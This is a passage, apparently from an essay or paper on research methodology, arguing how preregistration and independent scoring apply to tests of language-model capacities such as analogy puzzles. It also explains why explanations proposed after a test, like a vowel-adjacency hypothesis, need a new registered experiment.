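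Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory work where a mistake could do serious harm, as in medical or legal software. This limit also seems sensible for capacity claims. A researcher curious about letter puzzles can explore freely, but a company that wants to tell hospitals its model can calculate drug doses should register the test first.

As Socart points out, preregistration also makes it no easier to show that a method never works, because nobody can rule out every untried prompt. A registered failure therefore supports only the conclusion that the model could not solve these puzzles with this aid, these instructions and this much computation, not the broader claim that it cannot reason by analogy.

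People who have publicly predicted a result may also become more attached to it, as Socart warns. It would help if the defender and the critic both registered predictions and someone else scored the answers. Each would then want to find faults in the test that favoured the other side, and would have to find them before it was run.

### Explanations that come late

Suppose the model passes the control tasks but solves only 45 of the 100 puzzles. The defender reads its answers and notices that most of the mistakes came in alphabets where two vowels were next to each other. He proposes that the model confused such pairs with parts of ordinary words, a factor nobody had listed.

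The defender may publish his idea about the vowels as an exploratory finding. It can be a good explanation even though he proposed it after the test, as Neptune was for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. But the 100 answers can't confirm the idea, because he drew it from them. Anyone who searches 100 answers for patterns can expect to find a few by chance, and he may have considered dozens of others before he noticed the vowels. The registered verdict against the capacity stands until someone tests his idea on new answers.

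To test the explanation, he has to register a second experiment with new alphabets. He could predict that the model will solve 80 per cent of the puzzles when the tester keeps vowels apart, but at most 40 per cent when she puts them together. If the model does equally badly on both, the explanation is wrong, and the first failure still counts as evidence that the model lacks the capacity.

The defender might also find his explanation in someone else's work. Søgaard and colleagues describe researchers who see their results first and then take a matching hypothesis from earlier publications, so that it looks like a prediction. This is easy to do with language models because researchers have already blamed failures on counting, tokens, answer formats, output limits and much else. An earlier paper gives some reason to think that a factor is real, but it does not show that the defender expected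 it to matter in this test. If he did expect that, he could have put it in the plan.
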